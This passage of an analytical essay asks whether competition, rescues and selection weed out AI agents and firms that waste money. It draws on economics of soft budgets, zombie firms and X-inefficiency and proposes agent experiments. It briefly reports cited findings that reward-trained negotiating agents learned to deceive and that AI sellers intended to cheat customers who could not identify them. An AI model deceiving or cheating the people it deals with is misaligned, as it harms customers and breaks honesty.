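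Training may change this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) made agents better at one-to-one bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that rewarding agents for what they gain in a negotiation taught them to deceive.

Easy automated search probably makes exploiters more likely, but they have little reason to start with preference cycles. A seller that bargains as well as Opus can make over $2 extra on a $12 item, and one that replies first can win most of the orders. Each trip round the coffee cycle earns only three cents, and the seller has to find buyers who will keep trading. Buchanan and Foster found that models rarely had cycles but often responded to the order of the options, so an automated search would also find more of these order biases than cycles.

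A developer can defend its model by asking it the same 4,950 questions, for the same $4.95, and correcting any incoherent preferences it finds before selling the model. An agent can also make itself harder to study. One of the strongest programs in the freight tournament varies its offers at random so that opponents can't easily recognize its pattern, and limits the resulting loss to 5% of its expected result.

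Competition between sellers may protect AI agents less than it protects people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested AI traders in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. These markets approached the competitive price less reliably than markets with human traders did. An agent with cyclic preferences might therefore keep paying for swaps that would be almost free in a well-functioning market.

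### Losses that nobody notices

A developer is more likely to correct a weakness if its customers complain, but the employees in Anthropic's experiment saw little to complain about. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

Anthropic also asked the employees to rank their results from the four versions of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Even if people couldn't tell the difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, Anthropic could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. But an ordinary customer sees results from only one model and can't compare them as these employees could.

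If people don't notice that their agent overpaid by a fifth, they are even less likely to notice three cents lost to a preference cycle. A customer who does notice may not be able to fix the problem with better instructions. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its prices. The customer would have to realize that the model was at fault and switch to another.

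Buyers can put more pressure on sellers they recognize. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI experts selling to customers who couldn't judge what service they needed, like a car owner at a mechanic's. Over 16 rounds, the experts overcharged less and were less likely to provide too little service when customers could identify them, though they still often intended to cheat.

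Spare money may also make an agent less careful. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with the largest budgets got discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest, even though every buyer was told to get the lowest possible price. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount or go without. But Zhu and colleagues report that buyers who could afford the retail price tended to accept any offer within their budget. This supports part of the slack argument, since agents with more to spend put less effort into avoiding a loss. However, the loss came from weak bargaining, and it grew with the budget.

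A weakness can disappear even if the losses it causes go unnoticed. Anthropic found the difference between its models by having both trade the same goods, and any developer or consumer group could do the same and publish the results. The market Liu and colleagues built copies the richest agent whether or not anyone has noticed why the others are poorer. In most real markets, though, a model spreads because customers choose it. Developers are therefore under less pressure to fix a weakness when customers can't see the losses, unless someone else measures them.

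### Two versions of the same model

Haiku and Opus differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much an agent loses by having inconsistent preferences. Researchers could instead train two versions of one model. The first would learn to prefer a red token to a blue one, a blue one to a green one and a green one to a red one, each by a few cents. The second would learn from the same number of examples to rank the three colours consistently. Dragonevskiy made a small model's beliefs more consistent without reducing its accuracy, so researchers may be able to make a model's preferences more or less consistent without changing its skill.

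Before the market opened, the researchers would check that both versions bargained equally well over other goods and gave the same answers whichever option came first. They could add a third version that was consistent but trained to give in a little too early. Its losses would show how much an agent loses through weak bargaining in the same market.

All the buyers would start with the same goods, could refuse any trade and would deal with the same sellers. The sellers would have instructions to make as much profit as possible, but the researchers would tell only a few of them about the cycle. They would also charge sellers between nothing and a dollar for each question they asked a buyer. If sellers who weren't told about the cycle found and used it only when questions were cheap, that would show that low search costs make an exploiter likely. If even the sellers who knew about the cycle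 from the start couldn't profit from it, something other than the price of questions must be protecting the buyers, such as their memory of earlier trades or competition between sellers.

Comparing final wealth would probably miss a small loss. If luck makes the agents' final wealth vary with a standard deviation of $20, the researchers would need about 250 agents of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of $5, and about 6,300 for a loss of $1. They should therefore also count completed cycles.

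To test the slack argument, some agents should have $100 and others $10,000. Each should also have a human owner, who would receive either an ordinary statement of the final balance or one listing every completed cycle. The owners would then choose which version to use next.

Finally, the researchers could run the market for many rounds under three replacement rules, each replacing the same number of agents. One would copy the richest agents, another whichever version the owners chose, and the third agents picked at random. If the consistent version spread when the market copied the richest agents, but not when owners with ordinary statements chose, the inconsistent version would be surviving because its owners couldn't see the losses. If copying the richest agents spread the consistent version no faster than random copying did, the losses would be too small for selection to act on in the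 time available.

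## What happens when someone else pays the losses

An agent with $100 that loses $10 a year to inconsistent preferences will run out of money in ten years. If someone else gives it $10 every January, it can carry on indefinitely. An inconsistent agent can therefore survive without slack of its own, as long as someone else pays for its losses.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this situation in state firms under socialism. He called an organization's expectation that someone else will cover its losses a soft budget constraint.

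### Copper at any price

Kornai (1986) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that a firm's budget constraint softens when the firm no longer has to match its spending to its earnings, because another institution, usually the state, will pay the difference. The state can do this through subsidies, tax exemptions or loans on easy terms. Kornai measures softness by the manager's estimate of the chance of a rescue, so a budget can be soft before the firm has lost anything.

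Suppose a factory manager is willing to give up to 120 forints of the factory's money for a kilo of copper. If the factory pays its own bills, he buys copper at 100 forints and stops when the price reaches 150. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that the state will cover his overspending, he expects a kilo to cost the factory an average of 10 forints when the price is 100 and 15 when it is 150, so he buys at both prices.

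When many managers do this, firms want more copper than there is. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who credits Kornai with showing how firms that never had to close caused shortages throughout the economy, because they demanded more and more and hardly responded to prices.

An expected rescue also weakens a manager's reasons to fix an inconsistency. If two departments waste 1,000 forints on contradictory orders, he expects the factory to lose only 100 of them. Getting the departments to agree takes time and may start a quarrel, and the state doesn't compensate him for either. The state loses the other 900 forints, so it has a stronger reason to step in than he does.

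### A loan the bank should have refused

Economists mostly attributed soft budgets to politics, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit can have the same problem.

Suppose ten people each ask a bank for $1 million. Nine have quick projects that will return $1.3 million after a year. The tenth has a slow project, which will return nothing after a year and then need a second million. The applicants know which kind of project they have, but the bank finds out only after lending the first million.

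The slow project has an 80% chance of paying $2 million at the end of the second year if the bank supervises it closely, which costs $400,000, and a 40% chance otherwise. With close supervision, the bank would spend $2.4 million to get back $1.6 million on average, so it would refuse the loan if it recognized the project at the outset.

Once the first $1 million is gone, the bank can spend another $1.4 million and get back $1.6 million on average, or close the project and get nothing. Continuing leaves it $200,000 better off than closing, so it continues, and loses $800,000 on the project overall.

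The bank could threaten at the start to close any project that isn't finished in a year. In the model, the tenth applicant benefits from completing her project but would regret starting one that closed early, so she wouldn't apply if she believed the threat. She doesn't believe it because she can see that the bank will do better to keep funding her project than to close it. The bank still lends because it can't tell her from the other applicants and makes $2.7 million on the nine quick projects.

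The bank's preferences are consistent throughout. It would refuse to fund a slow project at the start but would pay to finish one later, because by then the first million is no longer part of the decision. An observer who saw only the refusal and the later payment might mistake this for a change of preference.

Now suppose each bank has only $1 million. To continue the slow project, the first bank needs a second bank to lend the other $1 million, but the second can't see how closely the first has supervised. If the second bank expected close supervision, it would ask to be paid $1.25 million when the project succeeded, because an 80% chance of $1.25 million is worth $1 million. The first bank would keep the other $750,000.

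Close supervision raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, but this is now worth only $300,000 to the first bank. Supervision costs $400,000, so the first bank won't do it. With a 40% chance of success, the second bank would need $2.5 million to break even, but the project can pay only $2 million. The second bank therefore refuses to lend, and the project closes. The tenth applicant foresees this and doesn't apply.

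Dewatripont and Maskin let the amount of supervision vary continuously, but the logic is the same. Write Π* for what a slow project returns on average, after the cost of supervision, when one bank finances it, and Π** for the same figure when two banks do. Both are in units of one year's loan. Splitting the lending makes the threat of closure credible when

Π* > 1 > Π**.

In the example, Π* is 1.2 and Π** is 0.8. The project is a loss from the outset because Π* is less than 2, the number of loans it needs.

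A lender that cares about the applicant's welfare is even more willing to keep funding a losing project. If finishing a project would cost a second $1 million and bring in only $950,000, a profit-seeking bank would close it, but a government that also counted a $100,000 benefit to the applicant would fund it.

The hard budgets that small lenders impose may deter some of the best projects along with the bad ones. Some slow projects are very profitable, but Dewatripont and Maskin show that people may avoid starting them if they can't rely on a second loan. In an extended version of the model, an economy can settle into small banks and only quick projects, even though everyone would do at least as well with large banks and some slow projects.

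### Closing Chinese state firms

In the late 1990s, under the slogan "Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small", the Chinese government planned to close or sell small state firms and merge large ones into groups whose managers would be accountable for profits. Hsieh and Song (2015), in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*, tracked the results using a national survey that covered every state-owned industrial firm and all but the smallest private ones. Because many state firms had registered as private companies, Hsieh and Song also checked who controlled each firm.

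| Share of firms closing each year | 1991–95 | 1998–2007 | 2007–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned | 0.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Private | 13.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

The private rate hardly moved, so a general rise in business failures can't explain the change. By 2007, the government had closed or privatized more than 80% of the state firms that existed in 1998. The firms that closed had produced about a third as much per worker as surviving private firms.

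The state firms that remained also improved. In 1998 they produced about 60% as much per worker as surviving private firms, and by 2007 about 75%. They had cut more than three million jobs, many of them probably unnecessary. In a 1995 survey, about half of state firms reported that more than 10% of their workers were idle and had no definite position.

But their output per unit of capital rose only from about 35% to 47% of the private level, and the gap had barely narrowed further by 2012. Hsieh and Song think state firms may still have had easier access to capital, and the same seems true of the firms the government had sold. If so, the government had hardened only part of these firms' budgets.

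Competition may have caused some of the improvement, because private firms were entering many of the same industries during the reforms, and productivity grew faster where more of them entered. Large state firms gained on private firms of similar size, while small firms that stayed state-owned fell further behind.

It is also unclear how much the closures helped the economy. In Hsieh and Song's model, the closures changed industrial output in 2007 by between −0.5% and 0.4%, depending on the assumptions. The estimated effect of changes within surviving state firms ranges more widely, from −4.6% to 13.2%. It is positive if China can draw on foreign capital at a fixed interest rate. If China's supply of capital is fixed, the effect is negative, because firms that use capital poorly take it from firms that use it better.

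Some loss-making firms still got help after the reforms, but on worse terms for their managers. ShaoSteel, a steelmaker owned by local governments, lost almost $400 million between 2008 and 2012 before a more successful state group took it over. According to news reports, the new owner replaced the senior managers. A manager who expects to be dismissed when his firm is rescued has much more reason to avoid losses than one who expects to keep his job.

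### Firms that paid too little interest

Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land later lost about half its value. Many companies could no longer repay their banks. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) examines how the banks kept some of them in business, and calls those companies zombies.

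The banks had a reason to hide the losses. If a bank classed a loan as at risk, it usually had to set aside 70% of the loan's value. If it eased the terms instead, for example by cutting the interest rate, it could put the loan in a category that required at most 15%. On a loan of ¥100 million, this freed at least ¥55 million, which mattered to a bank close to the legal minimum for capital.

Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* describes a similar incentive for government officials. An official who supervises a failing state firm may prefer to keep funding it and hope that it recovers, because selling it would mean admitting the loss and his own failure. In both cases the payer is spending someone else's money, so the payer has a soft budget too.

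Caballero and colleagues couldn't see which loans the banks had subsidized, so they calculated the least interest that a very safe company would normally have paid on its debts. They counted a firm as a zombie if it paid less than that. They deliberately ignored profits and productivity. If they had defined zombies as unproductive firms, they would have found that industries full of zombies were unproductive whether or not the subsidies did harm.

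They applied this test to between 1,844 and 2,506 companies a year, all listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, from 1981 to 2002. Until 1993, zombies were 5% to 15% of the firms. After 1994 they were more than a quarter, but they were smaller than average and held only about 15% of the assets. Their share of assets rose from about 4% to 20% in construction, but only from 3% to 10% in manufacturing. Caballero and colleagues suggest that manufacturers faced so much foreign competition that protecting them would have been too expensive.

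Zombie firms can harm healthy competitors by holding prices down and keeping workers that other firms could employ. Suppose a haulage company with circular preferences spends $1,000 on a trip that a consistent rival could make for $950. If a bank covers the company's losses, the company can charge $900 and take the customer, and the rival shrinks even though it wastes less.

Caballero and colleagues found evidence of this kind of harm. When zombies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, healthy firms' yearly investment was lower by about 2.3% of their capital, and zombies' investment was lower by about 1.4% of theirs. Healthy firms also hired less. If zombies had stayed as rare as they were before 1993, a typical healthy wholesaler would have invested more over ten years, by about 43% of its capital, or more than three and a half years' normal investment. A more cautious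 estimate is 17% of its capital.

An industry already in trouble would have had both more zombies and less investment, so Caballero and colleagues compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year. The extra harm to healthy firms' investment remained. The effect on their hiring became less certain, and was no longer statistically significant once the comparison also accounted for each firm's sales growth.

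The interest test also misclassifies some firms. It often missed companies that the Japanese press had listed as deeply in debt, and some of the firms it classified as zombies may have had a sound business but too much debt. Lending to such a firm can be a good investment.

Both studies apply to incoherent preferences only by analogy, but they show that firms can remain inefficient for years if someone else covers their losses. The Japanese results also suggest that this support can cause better-run firms to shrink.

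### Agents that spend their operators' money

An AI agent usually spends the money of its operator, the person or company that runs it. If the agent loses $10 a day, the operator becomes poorer and the agent does not, so pressure to correct the agent has to come from the operator, or from a developer who wants to keep the operator as a customer.

Kornai's managers overspent because they expected a rescue. An agent might do the same if its instructions say it can ask for a bigger budget. Training could also lead an agent to overspend, even if it expects no rescue. If a developer rewards the agent for finished tasks and subtracts nothing for what it spends, the training gives it no reason to save money. The buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested behaved much like this. They tended to accept any price within their budgets, though nobody had promised them more money.

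An operator can also end up in the same position as Dewatripont and Maskin's bank. Suppose a company wants its customer records in a new format, a job worth $1,000 to it, and expects an agent to finish for $600. The agent spends the $600 and is half done, partly because it converted some records from format A to B, from B to C and back to A. Finishing will cost another $600. The company pays, because $600 is less than $1,000, and so spends $1,200 on a job it would have refused at that price.

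Requiring a second manager to approve the extra money wouldn't help much. She would also see that $600 buys a job worth $1,000, and approve it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second bank refuses because it can't check the first bank's supervision and has to leave the first bank enough of the return to make supervision worthwhile. Two managers in one company who share all the information and want the same result don't have this problem, so the second manager doesn't have the bank's reason to refuse.

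Software can refuse any payment above a fixed limit, which makes a hard budget easier to enforce on an agent than on a steelworks. But the limit binds the operator only if the people who want the job finished can't raise it. A limit that nobody can raise will also stop some jobs that are worth finishing.

### When operators step in

Even an operator that bears every loss may reasonably accept some. Suppose an agent runs a small shop and loses $50 a week by reselling goods below cost. If checking its orders would take $80 of a manager's time each week, the operator is better off accepting the loss. If the agent loses $500 a week, checking is worthwhile. If a one-time change that blocks sales below cost costs $400, it pays for itself in eight weeks even when the loss is only $50 a week.

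An operator may also cover losses to learn something. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop, was a trial of the model as well as a business. A developer running such a trial may let a loss continue for a while to see whether the model corrects it, and then change the model, its tools or its instructions before the next phase. The developer's willingness to fund another phase is weak evidence of a soft budget, because the information may be worth the money. It would be better evidence if an ordinary shopkeeper kept paying for the same mistakes.

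Trials like this can show which losses make a payer step in, but not always which remedy worked. If a developer gives the agent a stronger model and stricter rules at the same time and the shop starts making a profit, either change could be the cause. The agent may also still have inconsistent preferences but no longer have the chance to act on them, as when an operator forbids an agent with circular preferences to resell anything.

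In a large company, the person who decides whether to keep an agent is often spending the company's money. If she chose the agent, she is in much the same position as Guriev's official. Replacing it would show that she had made a mistake, while a loss of $50 a week can go unnoticed in a departmental budget. The company's owners would want her to replace it, but they may never see the figures.

### What would show that an operator's budget is soft

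Researchers could start by checking operators' records for how often an agent reaches its spending limit, who raises it, and whether the increases follow profits or losses. They could also compare how often operators shut down loss-making and profitable agents. If loss-making agents were no more likely to be shut down, that would suggest soft budgets, unless operators were keeping them for experiments or some other benefit.

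Hidden subsidies would be harder to find, but researchers could adapt the method used in Japan. An agent business that pays less for computing than the lowest price available to ordinary customers is probably receiving a subsidy. Researchers could then check whether unsubsidized competitors grow more slowly in markets with many such businesses, as healthy firms did in Japanese industries with many zombies.

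To test whether expecting a rescue changes an agent's behaviour, researchers could give identical agents the same job and the same $500 budget. They would tell half the agents that the limit is final and the other half that they can ask for more, then compare how much each group wastes before any agent reaches the limit. If the second group wastes more, expecting help makes the agents less careful, as Kornai found with managers. If both groups waste the same amount, the waste is more likely due to how the developer trained the agents.

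In a similar experiment, researchers could show the same record of losses to either the manager who chose the agent or a colleague with no stake in the choice, and ask whether to keep funding the agent. If the managers who chose the agent were more likely to continue funding it, the company could enforce a stricter budget by giving the decision to someone else.

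## Whether competition makes surviving firms less wasteful

Even if nobody rescues it, a firm can waste money for years as long as its rivals leave it enough profit to cover the waste. Market selection changes which firms exist, but competition might also make a surviving firm's managers more careful, just as it might push an AI developer to correct an agent's inconsistencies before customers leave. Economists disagree about how often this happens, and some deny that the firms were wasting anything.

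### Why sloppiness can cost more than high prices

Economists used to measure the harm from monopoly by the sales lost when prices are too high. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, pointed out that this harm is usually tiny. If monopolies produce half of a country's output, charge 20% more than competitive firms would, and sell 30% less as a result, the loss is about half of 0.2 × 0.3, or 3% of what those industries produce, which is 1.5% of national output. Leibenstein thought even this much too high, because estimates put monopoly prices only about 8% above competitive ones. With that figure and a proportionally smaller drop in sales, the loss is 0.24%.

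As with the lamp shop's mistake, halving the price error cuts the loss to a quarter, but halving unnecessary costs only halves the loss. If a third of industries are monopolies and their managers let costs rise by 0.3%, the country loses 0.1% of its income, or 1% if costs rise by 3%. Arnold Harberger had estimated the whole loss from high monopoly prices in the United States at about 0.08% of income.

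Leibenstein called these unnecessary costs X-inefficiency. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), he chose the X because no existing term, such as "motivational inefficiency", covered everything he meant.

His evidence was a collection of cases. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. Then the worse refinery got new managers and began to improve quickly with the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization (ILO) raised labour productivity in seven Indian textile mills by between 5% and 250%. In other factories, they often cut unit costs by more than 25% through changes as simple as moving the machines or handling materials differently.

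Leibenstein called this evidence "spotty" and admitted that nobody had shown the firms to be typical. Some of the cases also involved extra inputs or luck, so the improvements don't reflect earlier waste alone.

### Competitors who are all equally lax

An industry can have many competing firms and still settle at costs higher than necessary. In Leibenstein's model, managers judge their costs against the industry's average in the previous period. They relax when the average is high, and some work harder to keep up when it falls.

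For example, suppose the lowest possible cost of making a chair is $8, and each manufacturer's cost is $6 plus 40% of the previous year's average. If the average starts at $15, it falls to $12 the next year, then to $10.80 and $10.32, and eventually settles at $10. If it starts at $8, it rises to $9.20, then $9.68, and also settles at $10. Every firm then wastes $2 a chair, but none has higher costs than its competitors.

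The model allows some firms to minimize costs, but it assumes that each firm is too small to affect the rest. If a manufacturer with costs of $8 grew until it made half the chairs, the average cost would settle at $8.75 and the other firms' costs at $9.50, so the others would waste $1.50 a chair instead of $2. AI developers could end up in a similar position if each corrected its agents' inconsistencies only until they were no worse than everyone else's.

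### Paying for a quiet life

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Pradhan and Ray (2016), in *Rational Inefficiency*, explain his reasoning. A monopolist weighs trouble and discomfort along with spending on wages and materials, and may stop short of the most profitable output because the last improvements would be too much trouble. If the owner of the lamp shop charges $61 instead of $60, she loses $52 a year. If finding the right price would take her a week, and she values that week at more than $52, she is better off leaving the price alone.

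An owner like this can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. She values both money and ease, and gives up some of one to get more of the other.

George Stigler made a similar argument against Leibenstein in 1976. When a manager takes the afternoon off, the firm makes fewer chairs but the manager gains leisure. An economist who counts only chairs will conclude that efficiency fell, although the firm is producing a different mix of things people want. Stigler attributed the remaining waste to ignorance and mistakes, and held that firms do minimize costs.

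Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied that labour contracts leave much of a job unspecified, so people can choose how hard to work, and that they often don't maximize anything. He argued that ignorance was not the main cause of inefficiency.

Yet Leibenstein's account of how people choose sounds a lot like maximizing. In 1966 he wrote that when competition is weak, many people give up some output for less pressure and better relations with colleagues. *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) quotes a later passage in which each person picks the combination of carelessness and guilt that "he feels most comfortable with". Stigler could accept both descriptions and count the comfort as an output.

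His objection works less well for the firm as a whole, because the manager enjoys the afternoon off and the shareholders lose profit. The shareholders can't prevent this because they can't write a contract that covers everything the manager does, or watch the manager closely enough to enforce one. The manager and the shareholders may each have consistent preferences, but they want different things, so an outsider who treats the firm as a single agent that wants profit will think it behaves inconsistently.

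The same mistake is possible with AI agents, such as the coffee roasters in *CoffeeBench* that traded in a circle to meet their revenue targets. But if an economist can add a new preference whenever a firm wastes money, no evidence could count against the claim that firms minimize costs. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, complains that committed critics of X-efficiency can explain away any study this way.

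We can limit such explanations by offering the manager the same comfort for less money. Suppose she pays an office cleaner $500 a month because she dislikes haggling. If another cleaner offers the same service for $300, handles the changeover and asks nothing of her, wanting to avoid effort gives her no reason to refuse. If she knows all this and still pays $500, her defenders need another explanation for the extra $200, such as her loyalty to the first cleaner.

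### More rivals, less to gain

If managers do use the firm's money to make their own work easier, competition should discourage them. But in Klaus Schmidt's model in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997), it also has an opposing effect. More competition makes a badly run firm more likely to close, so its manager works harder to save his job. It also reduces the firm's profits, which may make it less worthwhile for the owner to pay for that hard work.

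Suppose a manager could cut costs by doing a year of unpleasant work, for which he would want $50,000. If the firm has no rivals, it is in no danger, and only a bonus will persuade him. If it has rivals, he could lose his job unless he cuts costs, so he will accept a smaller bonus. But rivals also take customers, and cutting costs saves the owner less when the firm sells fewer goods.

| | No rivals | A few rivals | Many rivals |
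|---|---|---|---|
| What the cut saves the owner | $40,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| What a safer job is worth to the manager | $0 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Bonus he needs | $50,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Does the owner pay it? | No | Yes | No |

The manager makes the effort only when there are a few rivals. In Schmidt's example, effort likewise rises as the first competitors enter and falls once there are too many. He also identifies conditions under which more competition always reduces slack, so the effect in a particular industry has to be measured.

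An AI developer could face the same choice. If an inconsistency costs each customer $1 a year, a developer with a million customers could earn up to $1 million a year by correcting it, provided they would pay for the improvement. If rivals have left the developer with 10,000 customers, it could earn at most $10,000 a year from the correction, which may cost the same to make however many customers it has.

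### Laws that protected managers

Takeover laws in the United States helped researchers test whether managers respond to pressure, because the laws changed that pressure without changing much else about the business. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. If the managers have been wasting money, the buyer can replace them and profit by ending the waste, whereas someone who runs a money pump profits only while the victim's mistakes continue.

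Between 1985 and 1991, US states passed 30 "business combination" laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. *competition and managerial slack* (2009), a blog post about research on the laws, explains that buyers often borrowed to pay for a company, then used its assets to pay down the debt. The laws made hostile buyers wait before they could use those assets, which often made the takeover impossible.

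Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the quiet life?*, used these laws and data on individual plants to study what managers do when they are hard to remove. A company comes under the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, even if its plants are elsewhere, so two plants in the same town can belong to companies with different levels of protection. Comparing such plants helps rule out a local boom or slump as the explanation. They found that wages rose when managers gained protection, especially for white-collar workers.

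Higher wages fit the idea of a quiet life, since agreeing to a raise is easier than arguing. They also fit Cyert and March's account of slack, in which a firm pays its members more than they need to stay. Some of the money may have bought loyalty or better work, so the rise in wages alone doesn't show that it was wasted.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether competition could keep managers in check after laws had weakened the threat of takeover. After the laws passed, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition, but firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. Input costs, wages and overheads also rose only where competition was weak. Investors seem to have expected this. When newspapers first reported on the laws, share prices fell significantly for firms in uncompetitive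 industries, while the fall for other firms was small and not statistically significant.

These results are the best evidence here that competition makes surviving managers more careful. A nonsignificant result does not rule out a small increase in waste in competitive industries, and this method could not detect a few cents lost to circular trades. The comparison also assumes that the laws made a difference. A company that already had strong defences was no safer afterwards, and if a struggling company had lobbied for its state's law, its performance might have fallen even without the law.

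### Banks under pressure

Most later research on X-inefficiency compares firms with the best performers in their industry. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, reviews some of it and puts the average efficiency score at about 0.8, which means a typical firm could have produced the same output with 20% fewer inputs. Most of the studies he describes are about banks. Greek banks, for example, improved from 0.62 in 1993 to 0.9 in 2005, while the government was deregulating them and the country was joining the European monetary union.

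An industry's average can rise because the worst firms leave, even if the surviving firms don't change. Results for individual firms avoid this problem. Chiao Tung Bank in Taiwan scored 0.63 before privatization and 0.97 afterwards, although privatization changes an organization's owners and goals as well as the pressure on it.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. One study in Frantz's review found that the average Spanish bank's score rose from 0.53 in 1985 to 0.79 in 1995, while another put the average for 1986 to 2002 at 0.93. With estimates this far apart for the same country's banks in overlapping years, a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that a fifth of a bank's spending is waste. The scores also compare firms only with the best firms in the sample, so the chair makers, who all waste $2 a chair, would all get perfect scores.

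Frantz, who defends Leibenstein's theory, counts about 300 studies and says that almost all of them support it. But in his earlier letter he says his first 30 were studies whose authors had said their results were consistent with the theory. A count made that way can't show how often the theory fails. He also acknowledges that the studies rarely tested the psychological causes. For example, a bank may move closer to the best performers after deregulation because its managers are trying harder, or because it learned something from a new foreign competitor.

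### Ease or ignorance

The takeover laws didn't change what managers knew about running a factory, so if the laws caused performance to fall, the likely reason is that managers had less incentive to use what they knew. The ILO's visits provide a different kind of evidence. Its advisers taught managers better methods and results improved, which at first sight suggests that the managers hadn't known about the methods.

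But when advisers returned to some of the firms in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the firms were using their old methods again. Other firms had raised productivity in one part of a plant but never tried the same technique in the rest, though they easily could have. Leibenstein argues that these managers had the knowledge but lacked the motivation. That seems right for most of them, although a method can also stop working once the adviser who understood it has left.

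Other cases are harder to classify. In American copper mines, electric locomotives cut costs by 67%. Mines began using them in the mid-1920s, but by 1940 fewer than a third of locomotives were electric. Managers may have disliked the disruption or doubted the figures, or they may have sensibly waited for their old locomotives to wear out. A British study of 600 consulting jobs found that firms gained about twice the fees they paid. It is surprising that more firms didn't hire consultants, unless those that did had the most to fix.

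People can be ignorant because they have no reason to look. Leibenstein thought people have a good deal of "intellectual slack", half-formed knowledge that they work out in detail only when they need it. He cites a company president whose spending had missed the forecast by 30%. The company tried to change its production methods and hire engineering consultants only after that, though it could have done both at any time.

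An AI agent that doesn't get tired or value leisure won't waste money for Hicks's reason, the wish for a quiet life. It may still not notice its own inconsistencies, particularly if it makes each decision in a separate session and never sees the others. Training can also produce what looks like a preference for ease. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing quickly, it may learn to stop comparing offers early, much like the shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace*, which took the first proposal. The person who oversees the agent still wants a quiet life, and she may leave a $50 weekly loss alone to avoid the work of investigating it.

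Researchers could separate these causes by varying what an agent knows and what it stands to lose, one at a time. Suppose an agent keeps repeating a cycle of three trades and loses three cents per cycle. Researchers could show some copies of the agent a record of the completed cycles without changing the stakes. If those copies stop, they had been losing money because they didn't know about the cycle. Researchers could give other copies no record but a much smaller budget, and tell them to make it last. If these copies also stop, they may already have known enough and only lacked a reason to act on it.

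The second result could also mean that a small budget made the agent search for the leak, as the company president did. To check, researchers could give half the copies with small budgets access to their own trading logs. If only the copies with access stop, the small budget worked by making them look for information.

Researchers would have to adapt the ILO's approach of returning a year later before using it on an agent. A manager who goes back to the old method probably remembers the new one, but an agent that starts a new session without the record may have lost that knowledge. Researchers therefore couldn't infer anything about its motivation from a relapse. They would have to leave the record in the agent's instructions and reduce the stakes. If the agent then resumed the cycle, they could rule out ignorance as the reason.

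The agent may like trading. To test this, the researchers could describe the whole cycle and let the agent choose between completing it and keeping its original cup and its three cents. If the agent understands the offer and still chooses the cycle, whichever option is presented first, it is probably paying for something it wants, and telling it about the loss or cutting its budget won't make its preferences more consistent.

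## Whether inefficient organizations die out

Competition could also make an industry less wasteful without making any manager more careful, if wasteful firms close and better ones replace them. Sociologists who study organizational ecology think organizations change mostly this way. But the firms that close aren't always the wasteful ones.

### Change by replacement

*The Population Ecology of Organizations* (Hannan and Freeman, 1977) proposed an alternative to the usual view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman thought the pressures against changing an organization's structure were so strong that researchers should study competition and selection in whole populations instead. *Organizational Ecology* (Singh, 1990) reviews the research that followed. Its main claim is that organizations change little once founded, so a population changes as new ones open and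 old ones dissolve.

Suppose half the bicycle wholesalers in a country keep their stock records on paper, and ten years later every wholesaler there uses computers. The paper-based wholesalers may have bought computers, or they may have closed while new firms opened with computers. The share of firms using computers is the same in both cases, so only a history of each firm can show which happened.

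Carroll (1996) reports in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* that he and Michael Hannan found 2,149 American firms that produced cars between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 other organized attempts that failed. The number of producers in business peaked at almost 350 around 1910 and fell below 50 by 1945.

Carmakers died out in large numbers, but these counts don't show whether the worst-run ones went first. To find out, researchers need records of the failures as well as the successes, and small firms are easy to miss. Carroll points out that a rule excluding firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have left out Buick, Packard and Olds Motor Works in their early days. The Williamson Motor Car Company looked like a serious competitor in 1907, with $100,000 in capital, but it never produced a car.

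### What keeps an organization alive

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection favours organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers the same quality every time, and an accountable one can show which decisions and rules led to a result. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain that people demand accountability most when a product or service involves serious risk. For example, people want a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and may care less about whether every patient recovers completely.

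Neither quality is the same as efficiency. An airline that keeps a spare aircraft ready carries fewer passengers per plane than it could, but people who can't miss a meeting may choose it because the spare makes cancellations less likely.

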